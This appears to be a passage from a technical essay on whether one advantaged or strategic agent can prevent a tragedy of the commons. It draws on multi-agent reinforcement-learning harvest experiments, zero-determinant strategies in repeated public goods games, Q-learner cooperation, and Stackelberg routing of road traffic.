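In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. This is the paper's closest test of one advantaged agent among ordinary learners, although the agent's advantage was the beam and not a better ability to learn. It had the same learning algorithm and reward function as the other eleven.

The armed agent learned to guard a territory, in one typical episode the lower left corner of the map. It moved around less than the other eleven agents, kept them out with the beam, and generally maintained a healthy stock of apples inside. It also collected more apples than they did. The others generally failed to organise sustainable harvesting and depleted the unguarded area, which was most of the map.

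The armed agent benefits from restraint inside its territory because no other agent can take the apples it leaves. It has turned part of the commons into what economists call a private good, a resource that one user can keep for itself. Guarding a territory works better with apples than with Hannesson's fish, some of which strayed into the open sea. Apples stay where they are, and their regrowth depends only on the area within two squares of them, so an agent can look after its own corner even when the rest of the map is bare.

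A selfish armed agent does better to protect a small area and collect everything that grows there than to try to save the whole map. To keep all eleven rivals out of the game, it would need to score eleven hits every 25 steps, which would leave it little time to eat. If it kept only half of them out at any time, the other half would eat most of the apples that this saved.

So the 2017 claim holds if read literally, because the armed agent didn't change the outcome by restraining itself. But this one agent did change the outcome for itself and for part of the resource, without altering anyone's reward function. The others didn't need to understand anything for this to work, because an agent in time-out can't eat apples.

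People have used territories to solve similar problems, especially in fisheries. People also formed territories in laboratory experiments where they harvested a shared resource in a game much like this one.

### When everyone has a beam and the map has walls

An agent can also gain an advantage without the experimenter giving it one. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve equally armed agents on four maps to see whether territories would form when every agent could defend one. The first map had four walled regions with one entrance each. The second had the same walls, but the apples in one region were closer together, so they grew back faster. The third had extra entrances, and the fourth had no interior walls.

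Rewards were less equal where regions were easy to guard. The first agent to learn how to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. To see how long this advantage lasted, the researchers picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes of each run and followed it through the rest of training. The other agents eventually caught up on the plain single-entrance map, but never did on the map with one richer region. Learning first brought no lasting advantage on the other two maps.

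This result suggests that a clever agent could do well for itself, since all twelve agents had the same abilities and the winner's only advantage was that it learned sooner. But the winner needed a map with a door it could guard, and its success came largely at the others' expense.

### How much tagging is best for the group

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had studied games in which cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than a single move. They treated each learned policy as one choice and estimated its payoff by simulation. Their method was for two players, so to show how the group would fare with two armed agents, or five, Perolat and colleagues used a kind of diagram from Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Schelling's opening example was ice hockey, where many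 players went without helmets because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

A Schelling diagram describes a game with many players and two choices. Each choice has a line showing how much a player earns from it, depending on how many of the others choose each option. For the hundred people who drive or walk, the two lines are parallel, and the driving line is higher everywhere because driving is dominant. A third line shows the average earnings of all players, and its highest point is the best outcome for the group.

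In the apple game, each agent chooses between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent gets a higher return by tagging, whatever the others do. Tagging is therefore dominant, and in the only equilibrium all twelve agents tag. The conflict that saved the apples thus creates a smaller tragedy of its own. The average return is highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, but each of those seven would gain by switching to tagging.

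The diagram also shows that when more than five agents don't tag, each further agent that stops tagging helps the remaining taggers and hurts the non-taggers. Conversely, if one agent starts tagging in a group where nobody tags, all twelve agents gain, probably because whoever is in time-out isn't eating apples.

The lone tagger keeps its territory for itself and leaves the others to ruin the rest, so its solution is private, but the others may still be slightly better off than with no tagger. I put limited weight on this because the lines are averages from simulated games between ready-made policies, and agents that kept learning might react differently.

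After only 500 episodes, by contrast, every agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others, including the taggers. Yet the agents were learning to stop tagging during this phase, because an independent learner has no reason to keep doing something whose benefits go to others.

Newer diagrams cast doubt on another part of the 2017 claim, that taking typically dominates restraint. For *SocialJax*, a software suite for games of this kind, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built three versions of Commons Harvest, a successor to the apple game. They compared selfish agents with agents that had learned restraint because everyone shared one reward. In all three versions, an agent did better with the selfish policy if some of the others were selfish, but better with the restrained policy if all the others were restrained.

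If that holds generally, a group of restrained agents could be stable, and the hard part would be forming one. But the diagrams compare only two policies, and an agent that ate slightly more than its share without killing any patches might do better than either.

In the same comparison, a single selfish agent among restrained ones badly hurt the others on an open map by eating the last apple in patch after patch. When the apples were in two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much damage, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

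### The same rewards with a different update rule

The recovery from about episode 1,500 is the most hopeful result in the 2017 paper, but it may depend on the learning algorithm. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the same kind of game with two algorithms. With deep Q-learning they saw the 2017 pattern again, although they show only one run. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even with longer training or different algorithm settings.

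A Q-learner's behaviour follows directly from its value estimates. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that an actor–critic learner keeps a separate policy and uses a value estimate to guide changes to it. PPO is usually an actor–critic method, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. Both kinds of agent got a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing else, yet one group escaped the tragedy and the other didn't.

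Guo and colleagues found much the same with PPO in their own versions of the game. On the open map, their agents reached a return of 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward. On the map with two rooms, the returns were 71 and 338. Agents can guard those rooms with a beam, but a beam and a door were not enough for PPO agents to conserve the apples. One reason may be that the agents in the main training curves all share one neural network, which makes it harder for one to become a guard while the others don't.

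Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents could get stuck because PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. Once all the agents are greedy, all their new experience comes from a depleted map, which doesn't show them a better way to play. A deep Q-learner keeps learning from old experiences it has stored, including those from when the map was full. The researchers did not test this explanation.

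The difference could also come from how the agents explore. The deep Q-learners of 2017 kept acting at random on one step in ten throughout training, so each still fired the beam by chance about twelve times per episode. When apples became scarce and tagging began to pay off, they were bound to discover it. How often a PPO agent fires depends only on its policy, with no fixed minimum. If it learned early on, when apples were plentiful, that the beam was useless, it may hardly ever try it again. Caftory and colleagues did reward their PPO agents for acting unpredictably, but they cut this bonus to a tenth of its initial size during training. One could test this explanation by forcing PPO agents to fire at random occasionally.

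Deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained ten deep Q-learners with a time-out beam as the baseline for an experiment on reputation. Over 10,000 episodes, the average return per agent rose to about 67 and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, close to what it would be if the apples ran out halfway through each episode. The averages over ten runs show no third phase of recovery, even though training lasted several times longer than the 2017 agents needed to recover.

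Those agents could see only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents could see 20 squares ahead. An agent that can't see a rival coming will find it harder to guard anything. The map and the neural networks also differed, so we can't tell from these runs which change prevented the recovery. The same problem affects the comparison with PPO. Caftory's agents apparently played in groups of five, and it is hard to know from a single deep Q-learning run how often that algorithm would recover in their version of the game.

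The recovery therefore seems to depend on the update rule, and probably on details such as how much the agents explore and how far they can see. A clever agent trying to steer the others by influencing what they learn would need to know a lot about how they learn. The agent with the only beam needed to know much less, since its hits removed a rival for 25 steps under any update rule. Repeating that experiment with eleven PPO agents as the rivals would be useful. I expect the territory would survive and the rest of the map would stay bare.

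## What one player can enforce in a repeated public goods game

The apple-picking agents had no memory, so none could make its restraint depend on what the others had done. Mathematicians have worked out exactly what one player who remembers a single round can force on a group in a simpler game.

In the repeated public goods game, n players decide in each round whether to put 1 unit into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and splits the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. Each unit therefore returns r/n to every player, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff but raises the group's total. With four players and r = 2.4, each unit returns 0.6 to every player. Everyone earns 1.4 per round if all four contribute and 0 if nobody does, but a player who holds back while the other three contribute earns 1.8.

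Contributing corresponds to harvesting less, since a player gives up a private gain and everyone shares the benefit. The hundred people who choose between driving and walking are playing this game. A walker gives up 9 units and spares each person 1 unit, so r is about 11.

The game describes a fishery less well, because the pot cannot be depleted. Even if nobody contributes for a hundred rounds, the players can still earn the full 1.4 in the next round. A contribution also has the same value whatever the others do, whereas restraint in the fishery made fishing more attractive to everyone else. The results below therefore apply best to a commons that recovers quickly, such as a congested road.

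### Forcing a relation between payoffs

A memory-one strategy sets a player's probability of contributing in the next round for each possible outcome of the last one. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that some of these strategies force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) and *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to groups.

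The proof by Hilbe and colleagues uses the fact that a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It compares the player with one that repeats its last action, and so contributes with probability 1 after contributing and 0 after not contributing. The player's actual probability of contributing minus this 1 or 0 is the expected change in its contribution from one round to the next. Over M rounds these changes add up to at most 1 in either direction, so their average is at most 1/M in either direction and shrinks to zero as M grows.

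Now let the player tie each change to the payoffs of the last round:

$$\text{change} = \phi\,[\,s \times \text{own payoff} + (1-s)\,l - \text{others' average payoff}\,]$$

The player chooses the constants s, l and φ, where φ is positive and small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. Because the average change goes to zero, the average of the bracket must go to zero too. If π is the player's long-run average payoff and π̄ is that of the others, this means

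$$\bar\pi = s\,\pi + (1-s)\,l$$

The argument assumes nothing about how the others play, so the relation holds even if they have long memories or coordinate against the player. Press and Dyson derived the relation by writing the payoffs as determinants and showing that one player could make a determinant zero, hence the name "zero-determinant strategy".

The slope s determines how closely the others' payoffs follow the player's own, and the baseline l is what everyone earns if they all use the same strategy. A strategy with s = 1 is fair, because the player earns exactly what the others earn on average. The simplest fair strategy is proportional tit for tat, in which the player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the last round. With s between 0 and 1, the strategy is generous if l is the payoff from full contribution, because the player bears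 more of the loss than the others do whenever the group falls short of that payoff. It is extortionate if l is the payoff when nobody contributes, because the others then get only a fraction s of what the player gains. With s = 0, the strategy is an equaliser, which fixes the others' average payoff at l.

Hilbe and colleagues illustrate a generous strategy in the four-player game with l = 1.4, s = 2/3 and φ = 1/2. The formula gives these probabilities of contributing:

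| Other contributors in the last round | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After contributing | 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| After not contributing | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

In a round where the player and two others contributed, the player earned 0.8 and the other players earned 1.13 on average. The bracket is then 0.53 + 0.47 − 1.13 = −0.13, and adding half of that to 1 gives 0.93.

The next table compares this strategy with proportional tit for tat and with an extortionate strategy that has the same slope. Payoffs are long-run averages per round.

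| The player's strategy | If the others always contribute | If the others never contribute | What one of the others earns if it alone stops contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Everyone earns 1.40 | Everyone earns 0 | 1.60 instead of 1.40 |
| Generous | Everyone earns 1.40 | Player −0.22, others 0.32 | 1.71 instead of 1.40 |
| Extortionate | Player 1.62, others 1.08 | Everyone earns 0 | 1.38 instead of 1.08 |

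The strategy restricts the group to a line of possible outcomes, and the other players' behaviour determines where on the line they end up. A player can therefore enforce a relation between payoffs without forcing the others to cooperate. If nobody ever contributes, for example, everyone earns 0, which satisfies both the fair relation and the extortionate one.

### How group size limits control

An equaliser looks like the most powerful of these strategies, but it is the first to disappear as the group grows. If all the others contribute, they each earn at least r(n − 1)/n − 1, even when the player never contributes. If none of them contribute, they each earn at most r/n, even when the player always does. The player can hold them to the same payoff in both cases only if the first number is no larger than the second, which means

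$$r \le \frac{n}{n-2}$$

Pan et al. and Hilbe et al. both find this limit. An equaliser exists only in groups of at most three players when r = 2.4, and at most five when r = 1.6.

Pan and colleagues give an example with three players and r = 1.6, in which one player holds the other two to an average gain of about 0.15 per round, compared with 0.6 if everyone contributed. That player contributes with probability 0.31 after a round in which nobody contributed, but only 0.08 after one in which everybody did. To keep the others' average gain fixed, it has to offset whatever they do, so it helps them least when they have been most cooperative. The strategy would therefore be of little use to an agent trying to save a commons.

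Extortion survives in groups of any size, but within limits. Let the extortion factor be the player's payoff divided by the others' average. Its maximum in a large enough game is

$$\frac{(n-1)\,r}{(n-1)\,r-n}$$

With r = 2.4, the maximum is 2.25 for four players, 1.73 for a hundred, and never less than 1.71. It equals the ratio of a free rider's payoff to each other player's payoff when all the others contribute. So no extortionate strategy can do better, relative to the others, than a free rider among contributors. The same limit on the slope applies to generous strategies.

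Players can regain control by forming an alliance. Hilbe and colleagues let k players use the same zero-determinant strategy and add up the relations that each of them forces. The sum is a relation of the same form between the allies' average payoff and the outsiders' average payoff, with the slope

$$s_A = \frac{s(n-1)-(k-1)}{n-k}$$

An alliance that makes up at least (r − 1)/r of the group can fix the outsiders' average payoff anywhere between zero and the payoff from full contribution. With r = 2.4, that share is 58%. A smaller alliance may still have some control. In the four-player game, two allies can fix the average payoff of the other two anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1, which neither ally could do alone.

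Pan and colleagues concluded that several zero-determinant players can't control the others together and that "each fights his own battle". But their argument covers only the case where the product of two players' probabilities has to match a combination of payoffs. The allies don't need this, because each one enforces its own relation between payoffs and these relations can be added together. So the more optimistic result about alliances still holds.

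An alliance is less effective in some other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer, at a cost c, is enough to give everyone a benefit b, and further volunteers add nothing. In this game, even a large alliance can't push the extortion factor above b/(b − c).

### Games that end and pots that need a minimum

The relation is exact only in an endless game. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) covers games in which each round is followed by another with probability δ. Early rounds then still count toward the payoffs, so a player's opening move matters. An extortioner must start by not contributing, and a generous player by contributing.

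Fair strategies no longer exist for any δ below 1, and nearly fair strategies require a long game. In the four-player example, a player can enforce a slope of 2/3 if δ is at least 0.46, or about two rounds on average. Enforcing a slope of 0.9 requires an average of about seven rounds, and 0.99 requires about seventy.

A generous strategy is stable only if it is close to fair. If everyone uses the same generous strategy, nobody gains by switching as long as the slope is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1). This minimum is 2/3 for four players and 0.99 for a hundred. With r still at 2.4, a hundred players would need a game of about seventy rounds to reach it.

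Restraint in a commons may also do no good until it reaches a minimum level, for example if a fish stock can't breed when it is too small. In *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (2021), Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao modelled this with a pot that pays out only if at least m players contribute. If fewer do, the contributors lose what they put in.

Equalisers do not exist in this version, and a generous player has to stay closer to fairness. If the four-player game requires three contributors, the lowest slope for a generous strategy rises from 0.44 to 0.72, which rules out the strategy with s = 2/3. The limits on extortion don't change in this example, so a threshold can rule out some strategies that help the other players without further restricting those that exploit them.

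### When the other players learn

With a positive slope, the others do best as a group by contributing in every round, because their average payoff rises with the player's. But independent learners don't maximise this average. In the last column of the first comparison above, each learner gains by stopping while the others contribute, whichever strategy the player uses.

The fair player shows why. In the long run it contributes as often as the others do on average. If one learner contributes an extra unit, and the other learners don't react, the fair player adds 1/(n − 1) of a unit. The learner receives r/n of both, which comes to

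$$\frac{r}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right) = \frac{r}{n-1}$$

The extra unit costs 1, so the learner gains by contributing it only if r is greater than n − 1. This is always true with two players, so one clever player can give a payoff-seeking learner a reason to contribute. With four players and r = 2.4, the learner gets back only 0.8 against the fair strategy and 0.69 against generous or extortionate strategies with a slope of 2/3. No zero-determinant strategy returns more than the fair one.

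Among the hundred people who drive or walk, a single fair player would raise a walker's return from 11.1% to 11.2% of what the walker gives up, a difference too small for a learner to notice. In this case, the 2017 claim holds up well even against conditional strategies of this kind.

If k allies use proportional tit for tat, a learner gets back r/(n − k) for each unit it contributes, so it gains by contributing when k is greater than n − r. Two allies are enough in the four-player game, where each of the other two players gets back 1.2 for each unit, whatever the other does. Selfish learning then leads everyone to contribute fully and get a payoff of 1.4. But with a hundred people and r about 11, it would take 89 conditional walkers to give the remaining eleven a reason to walk.

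Learners also have to notice the return on contributing. With two fair allies among four players, a learner who contributes a unit gets back 0.6 at once, 0.4 in the next round, 0.13 in the round after, and smaller amounts later. Contributing is worthwhile only if the learner values each round more than 0.75 times as much as the one before. Even a learner who values all rounds equally gains just 0.2 per unit contributed, which is easy to miss when the other learner is experimenting too.

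Proportional tit for tat also has the weakness that it never starts cooperation. After a round without contributions, it contributes with probability 0, so cooperation can resume only if a learner contributes through random exploration. Generous players start contributing again on their own, and in the four-player game, two of them also make contributing worthwhile for the learners if each has a slope above 5/6. With a slope of 2/3, they are so forgiving that each learner does better by exploiting them.

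A zero-determinant strategy uses the same probabilities whether the other players are learning quickly, slowly or not at all. An agent that learns how its actions change the others' behaviour could adapt to them.

### People and evolving populations

Extortion depends on the other player giving in, and people often refuse. In an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues on the two-player prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, even though full cooperation would have earned them the most in both cases. A clever agent that demands too much may therefore get less cooperation than one that settles for an equal share.

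Refusing an extortioner can even be the stronger strategy. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, summarise work on "unbending" players, whose fixed strategies make offering a fair split the extortioner's best option. They also note that two extortioners cancel out each other's advantage, which is why extortion tends not to last in a population where players meet in pairs and successful strategies spread, unless the population is very small.

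Larger groups reverse this result. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, simulated populations whose members copy those who earn more. In groups of two, three or five, generous players could replace players who never contributed if the population was large enough. In groups of ten, generous players always died out in populations of up to 1,000. Extortioners did well in large groups, even though r grew with group size so that a contributor always got back 75% of its contribution.

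Copying successful players is a kind of learning, so the simulations are relevant to what would happen if many agents adopted these strategies. Other players may copy a generous agent in a small group but are more likely to exploit it in a large one.

Generosity may work for an alliance where it would fail for a single player. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of seven in which players outside the alliance used random memory-one strategies. Generous alliances, if large enough, earned more than fair or extortionate ones, which were more prone to mutual retaliation after someone defected. But the outsiders never changed their strategies, so none could learn to take advantage of the allies.

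### Two Q-learners without a clever agent

Simple learners can sometimes reach cooperation without a clever agent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that Q-learners with a memory of one round can move from always defecting to stable cooperation if their starting estimates lie in the right range. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) is a standard reference for the view that two simple Q-learners settle on mutual defection, which is wrong as a general rule.

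The proof uses a result from *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) that three symmetric strategies are consistent with their own Q-values in this setting. They are always defecting, the grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. The learners' starting estimates help determine which strategy they reach.

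Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector) show how the learners can reach Pavlov. A γ of 0.6 is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 to each player, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 7.5.

Suppose the learners begin by defecting, but their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 3. This is optimistic, because it is higher than the 2.5 that defecting brings. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defecting falls towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3, they both cooperate.

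They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between cooperating and defecting. As they do, their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 4.375. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 4.375 and 7.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and they keep cooperating. That estimate then rises towards 7.5.

Neither learner tries to influence the other. The proof also covers learners that explore at a low rate, and experiments with deep Q-learning produced similar cooperation.

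But the two players share a single table of estimates, so without exploration they always change their behaviour at the same moment. Two separate learners might switch at different times. If one tried cooperating while the other was still defecting, it would get the worst payoff in the game and lower its estimate for cooperating. A hundred separate learners would be even less likely to switch together. A clever agent also can't change the others' starting values or update rules.

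## Road traffic with a controlled share of cars

A congested road is a common-pool resource that recovers within minutes. A clever agent, such as a navigation company or the operator of a driverless fleet, may control many cars at once. Mathematical models of traffic show precisely what share of the cars it must control to prevent the tragedy.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join the same two towns. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it.

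The short road never takes longer than the wide one, so selfish drivers all choose it and all spend an hour. If only an amount x took it, the average time would be

$$x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x(1-x)$$

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where the average is 3/4 of an hour.

The time saved, x(1 − x), has the same formula as the total earnings in the ten-user fishery, but each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Pigou's roads are therefore like a fishery with infinitely many users, where selfish behaviour destroys the whole gain.

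Suppose a controller directs half of the traffic and sends all of it down the wide road. The other half take the short road, which now takes half an hour, so the average travel time is 3/4 of an hour. The controller reaches the social optimum by keeping its cars off the short road whatever the other drivers do, so it needs no threats or memory. Its cars still take an hour, as they did when everyone was selfish, but any one of them could save half an hour by switching to the short road.

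A single car has little effect on total travel time. If a million cars all use the short road and one moves to the wide road, its own trip takes no longer, and the others save about one hour in total. The best split of cars between the two roads would save 250,000 hours.

Even a selfish fleet operator can help. If it controls half the traffic and minimises only its own cars' travel time, it sends half of its cars down each road. The short road then carries 0.75 of the traffic, and the average time over all traffic falls to 0.81 hours, achieving three quarters of the possible saving. In the fishery, a selfish leader made things worse because the others took less when it took more. Here the other drivers stay on the short road as long as it is quicker, so sending more of the operator's cars there would only slow its fleet down.

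### When other drivers fill the gap

If the traffic doubles to 2, selfish drivers split evenly between the roads, and everyone spends an hour. The optimum still has 1/2 on the short road, for an average of 7/8 of an hour. A controller of half the traffic can again send all its cars down the wide road, but everyone still spends an hour. The other drivers have a combined size of 1, which is enough to slow the short road to an hour.

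Let D be the total traffic and s the controlled share. The uncontrolled traffic is (1 − s)D, and the short road stops being quicker at a load of 1. Restraint has an effect only if

$$(1-s)\,D < 1$$

To reach the optimum, the controller must bring (1 − s)D down to 1/2 or less.

| Total traffic | Controlled share below which restraint changes nothing | Controlled share needed for the optimum |
|---|---|---|
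| 1 | None | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |

So unconditional restraint works when the other users can't use up what the restrained ones leave. This was true for the lone walker among the hundred people, but not for the abstaining user in the fishery. A busy road is often more like the fishery, because faster journeys also attract people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

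### What a controlled share can guarantee

Researchers call this kind of control Stackelberg routing, because the controller commits first, like the leader in the fishery. In 1997 Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda worked out when a network manager in this position could bring traffic on parallel links to the optimum.

For parallel roads, we can find the necessary share by comparing selfish traffic with optimal traffic. The leader has to supply the full optimal load on every road that selfish drivers would underuse. We then set those roads aside and repeat the comparison for the remaining roads and drivers. With Pigou's roads and a total traffic of 2, selfish drivers put 1 on the wide road, while the optimum is 1.5. The leader therefore needs 1.5 out of 2, which is the 75% in the table.

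A leader with a smaller share of the cars can still limit the damage. Damage is usually measured by the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time when drivers are selfish divided by the lowest possible total. For Pigou's roads with a traffic of 1, it is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden analysed a strategy called Largest Latency First in a 2004 paper on Stackelberg scheduling. The leader works out the optimal traffic, then fills the roads to their optimal loads, slowest first, until it runs out of cars. On parallel roads, a leader with a share s of the cars keeps the total travel time to at most 1/s times the optimum. If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the limit is 4/(3 + s) times the optimum.

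| Controlled share | Limit for any travel times | Limit for straight-line travel times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.33 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.07 |

These are worst cases. Controlling half the traffic was enough to reach the exact optimum on Pigou's roads, but on other roads the average time can come close to the limit of twice the optimum. Suppose the short road takes no time until 49% of the traffic uses it, then slows sharply and takes an hour at 50%. The optimum puts 49% there, and the average trip takes 0.51 hours. If the leader sends its half down the wide road, the uncontrolled drivers are still enough to fill the short road to 50%, so everyone spends an hour. A fish stock that collapses below a certain size has a similar threshold.

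Even on parallel roads, finding the leader's best strategy can be computationally hard. Kumar and Marathe (2001), in *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*, showed how to compute one that is nearly as good. For roads that cross and share sections, *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* describes a family of networks with a single origin and destination that rules out any general guarantee of this kind, whatever strategy the leader uses.

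A simpler strategy, SCALE, divides the controlled cars among the roads in the same proportions as the optimal traffic. A leader with half the cars puts half the optimal load on each road. On Pigou's roads, the selfish fleet operator chose exactly this split. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) adapts SCALE to roads where driverless and human-driven cars add to congestion differently, and derives upper limits on the price of anarchy for such roads.

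In practice, the followers may not respond as the theory assumes. *TASR* (2024), which proposes a routing method based on travellers' trust, argues that drivers outside the scheme can't see which routes the controlled cars have taken or coordinate with each other. This matters most for trips people make only once. Commuters who drive every day don't need to see the other cars' routes, because they can learn from their own travel times which road is quicker.

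### One automated car on a ring road

The best-known experiment with real drivers studied a different kind of congestion, the stop-and-go wave. In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can make the driver behind brake harder, and the disturbance grows into a wave that travels backwards along the road. The experiment, reported in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017), tested whether one car could remove such waves.

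The researchers put 21 cars, or 22 in one experiment, on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. People drove all but one normally. Their instructions were to follow the car ahead and concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the traffic themselves. The remaining car could switch between ordinary driving and a control mode, though a person always steered it. Each run lasted seven to ten minutes, and the researchers let a wave persist for at least 45 seconds before switching on the control.

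The controlled car was meant to drive at the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then used the gap to avoid braking when that car slowed down. In experiment A, software followed a target speed that an observer supplied. In experiment B, a trained driver did the same using a speedometer and instructions, such as to average 14 miles per hour unless safety required a lower speed. In experiment C, software estimated the right speed from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

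| Experiment | Variation in speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software, target from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: software, own estimate | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

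Each cell compares the period with a wave to the best period under control. This makes the results of experiments A and B look better than they were, because the researchers tried several target speeds in those experiments. In experiment A, 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, had to brake, and started a wave again.

The evidence is much stronger for smoother driving and lower fuel use than for higher throughput. In experiment C, throughput fell by 2.5%. In experiment A, throughput peaked at 2,133 cars per hour after the researchers had switched the control off, even though the wave was returning. The controlled car may therefore not have caused all of the earlier increase.

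One car in 21 had so much influence because every wave on a single-lane ring has to pass through every car, and any one driver can stop it. The controlled car also gave up almost nothing, since it covered the same distance as the rest and braked less. The waves come from unstable reactions between drivers, without the conflict between private and common interest that drives the tragedy of the commons.

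The human drivers reacted to the car ahead, but they didn't learn a strategy. They had instructions to follow, only a few minutes on the track, and nothing to gain by driving differently. On a road with several lanes, drivers might learn to move into the gap a controlled car leaves. Stern and colleagues recognise that large gaps could cause lane changes and set off new waves.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) later tested smoothing on a real motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, they report that one automated vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed and the speed differences between vehicles, which they measured with roadside cameras that tracked all the traffic. The result suggests that smoothing can work outside a ring, but the test was too short to show how drivers would adapt to such vehicles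 over months.

### Drivers who learn without regret

A theory of steering learners needs some assumption about how they learn. The most common one is that they are no-regret learners, as in the drive-or-walk example, which leaves their update rules open. Let aₜ be the learner's action in round t, and u(a, t) the payoff that action a would have brought in that round, given what the others did. The learner's regret after T rounds is

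$$\text{Reg}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,t)$$

A no-regret learner's average regret, Reg(T)/T, shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do. A learner can achieve this by keeping a weight for each road and choosing roads at random in proportion to their weights. After each day, it shrinks each road's weight, and shrinks it more the longer the trip on that road took. With a suitable step size, regret grows no faster than √T, so average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

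Under this assumption, the controller of Pigou's roads also succeeds with learners. As long as it keeps half the traffic on the wide road, the short road never takes more than half an hour. Each trip an uncontrolled driver makes on the wide road then adds at least half an hour to the driver's regret for not always taking the short one. A no-regret driver must make such trips more and more rarely, so the traffic approaches the optimum whatever update rules the drivers use.

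### Advice that some people follow

A central authority that controls no cars might still give advice, which can work surprisingly well in games with both a good and a bad equilibrium. The talk *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, by Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, compares places where everyone drives with places where everyone uses and pays for good public transport. In its simplest example, n travellers choose between two routes, and the users of each route share its cost equally. One route costs n in total and the other costs 1.

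With a hundred travellers on the expensive route, each pays 1. Someone who moves alone to the cheap route also pays 1, so nobody has a reason to move. But once one person has moved, the next can pay 1/2 instead of 1.01, and everyone soon follows. A single clever agent can therefore rescue the group here by moving unconditionally, and it loses nothing. If the cheap route cost 10, the first person to move would temporarily pay 10, and nine people would have to move before a tenth gained by moving.

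Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, asked how many people have to follow such advice. In their model, a random share of the players follows it for a while as the others respond selfishly, and afterwards everyone acts selfishly. The answer depends on the game:

- When players share costs fairly, any share s is enough to bring the total cost within a constant multiple of 1/s times that of the best equilibrium.
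- In games where players want to match their friends and differ from their enemies, less than half achieves almost nothing, while more than half comes close to the optimum.
- When players choose which of several unequal machines will run their jobs, no share short of everyone is enough.

*Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) found that advice reaching a small constant fraction of the agents brought two further classes of games close to the optimum. In covering games, agents together have to meet a set of requirements at low cost, and in packing games they have to fit within shared limits.

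People may seem unlikely to follow advice against their own interest, even briefly. In the paper that shares its title with the talk, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013) let each player choose between following the advice and playing selfishly. The players try both and come to rely on the one that serves them better. The authority contributes only information about the game as a whole, and for many games this is enough to lead the players quickly to a good outcome.

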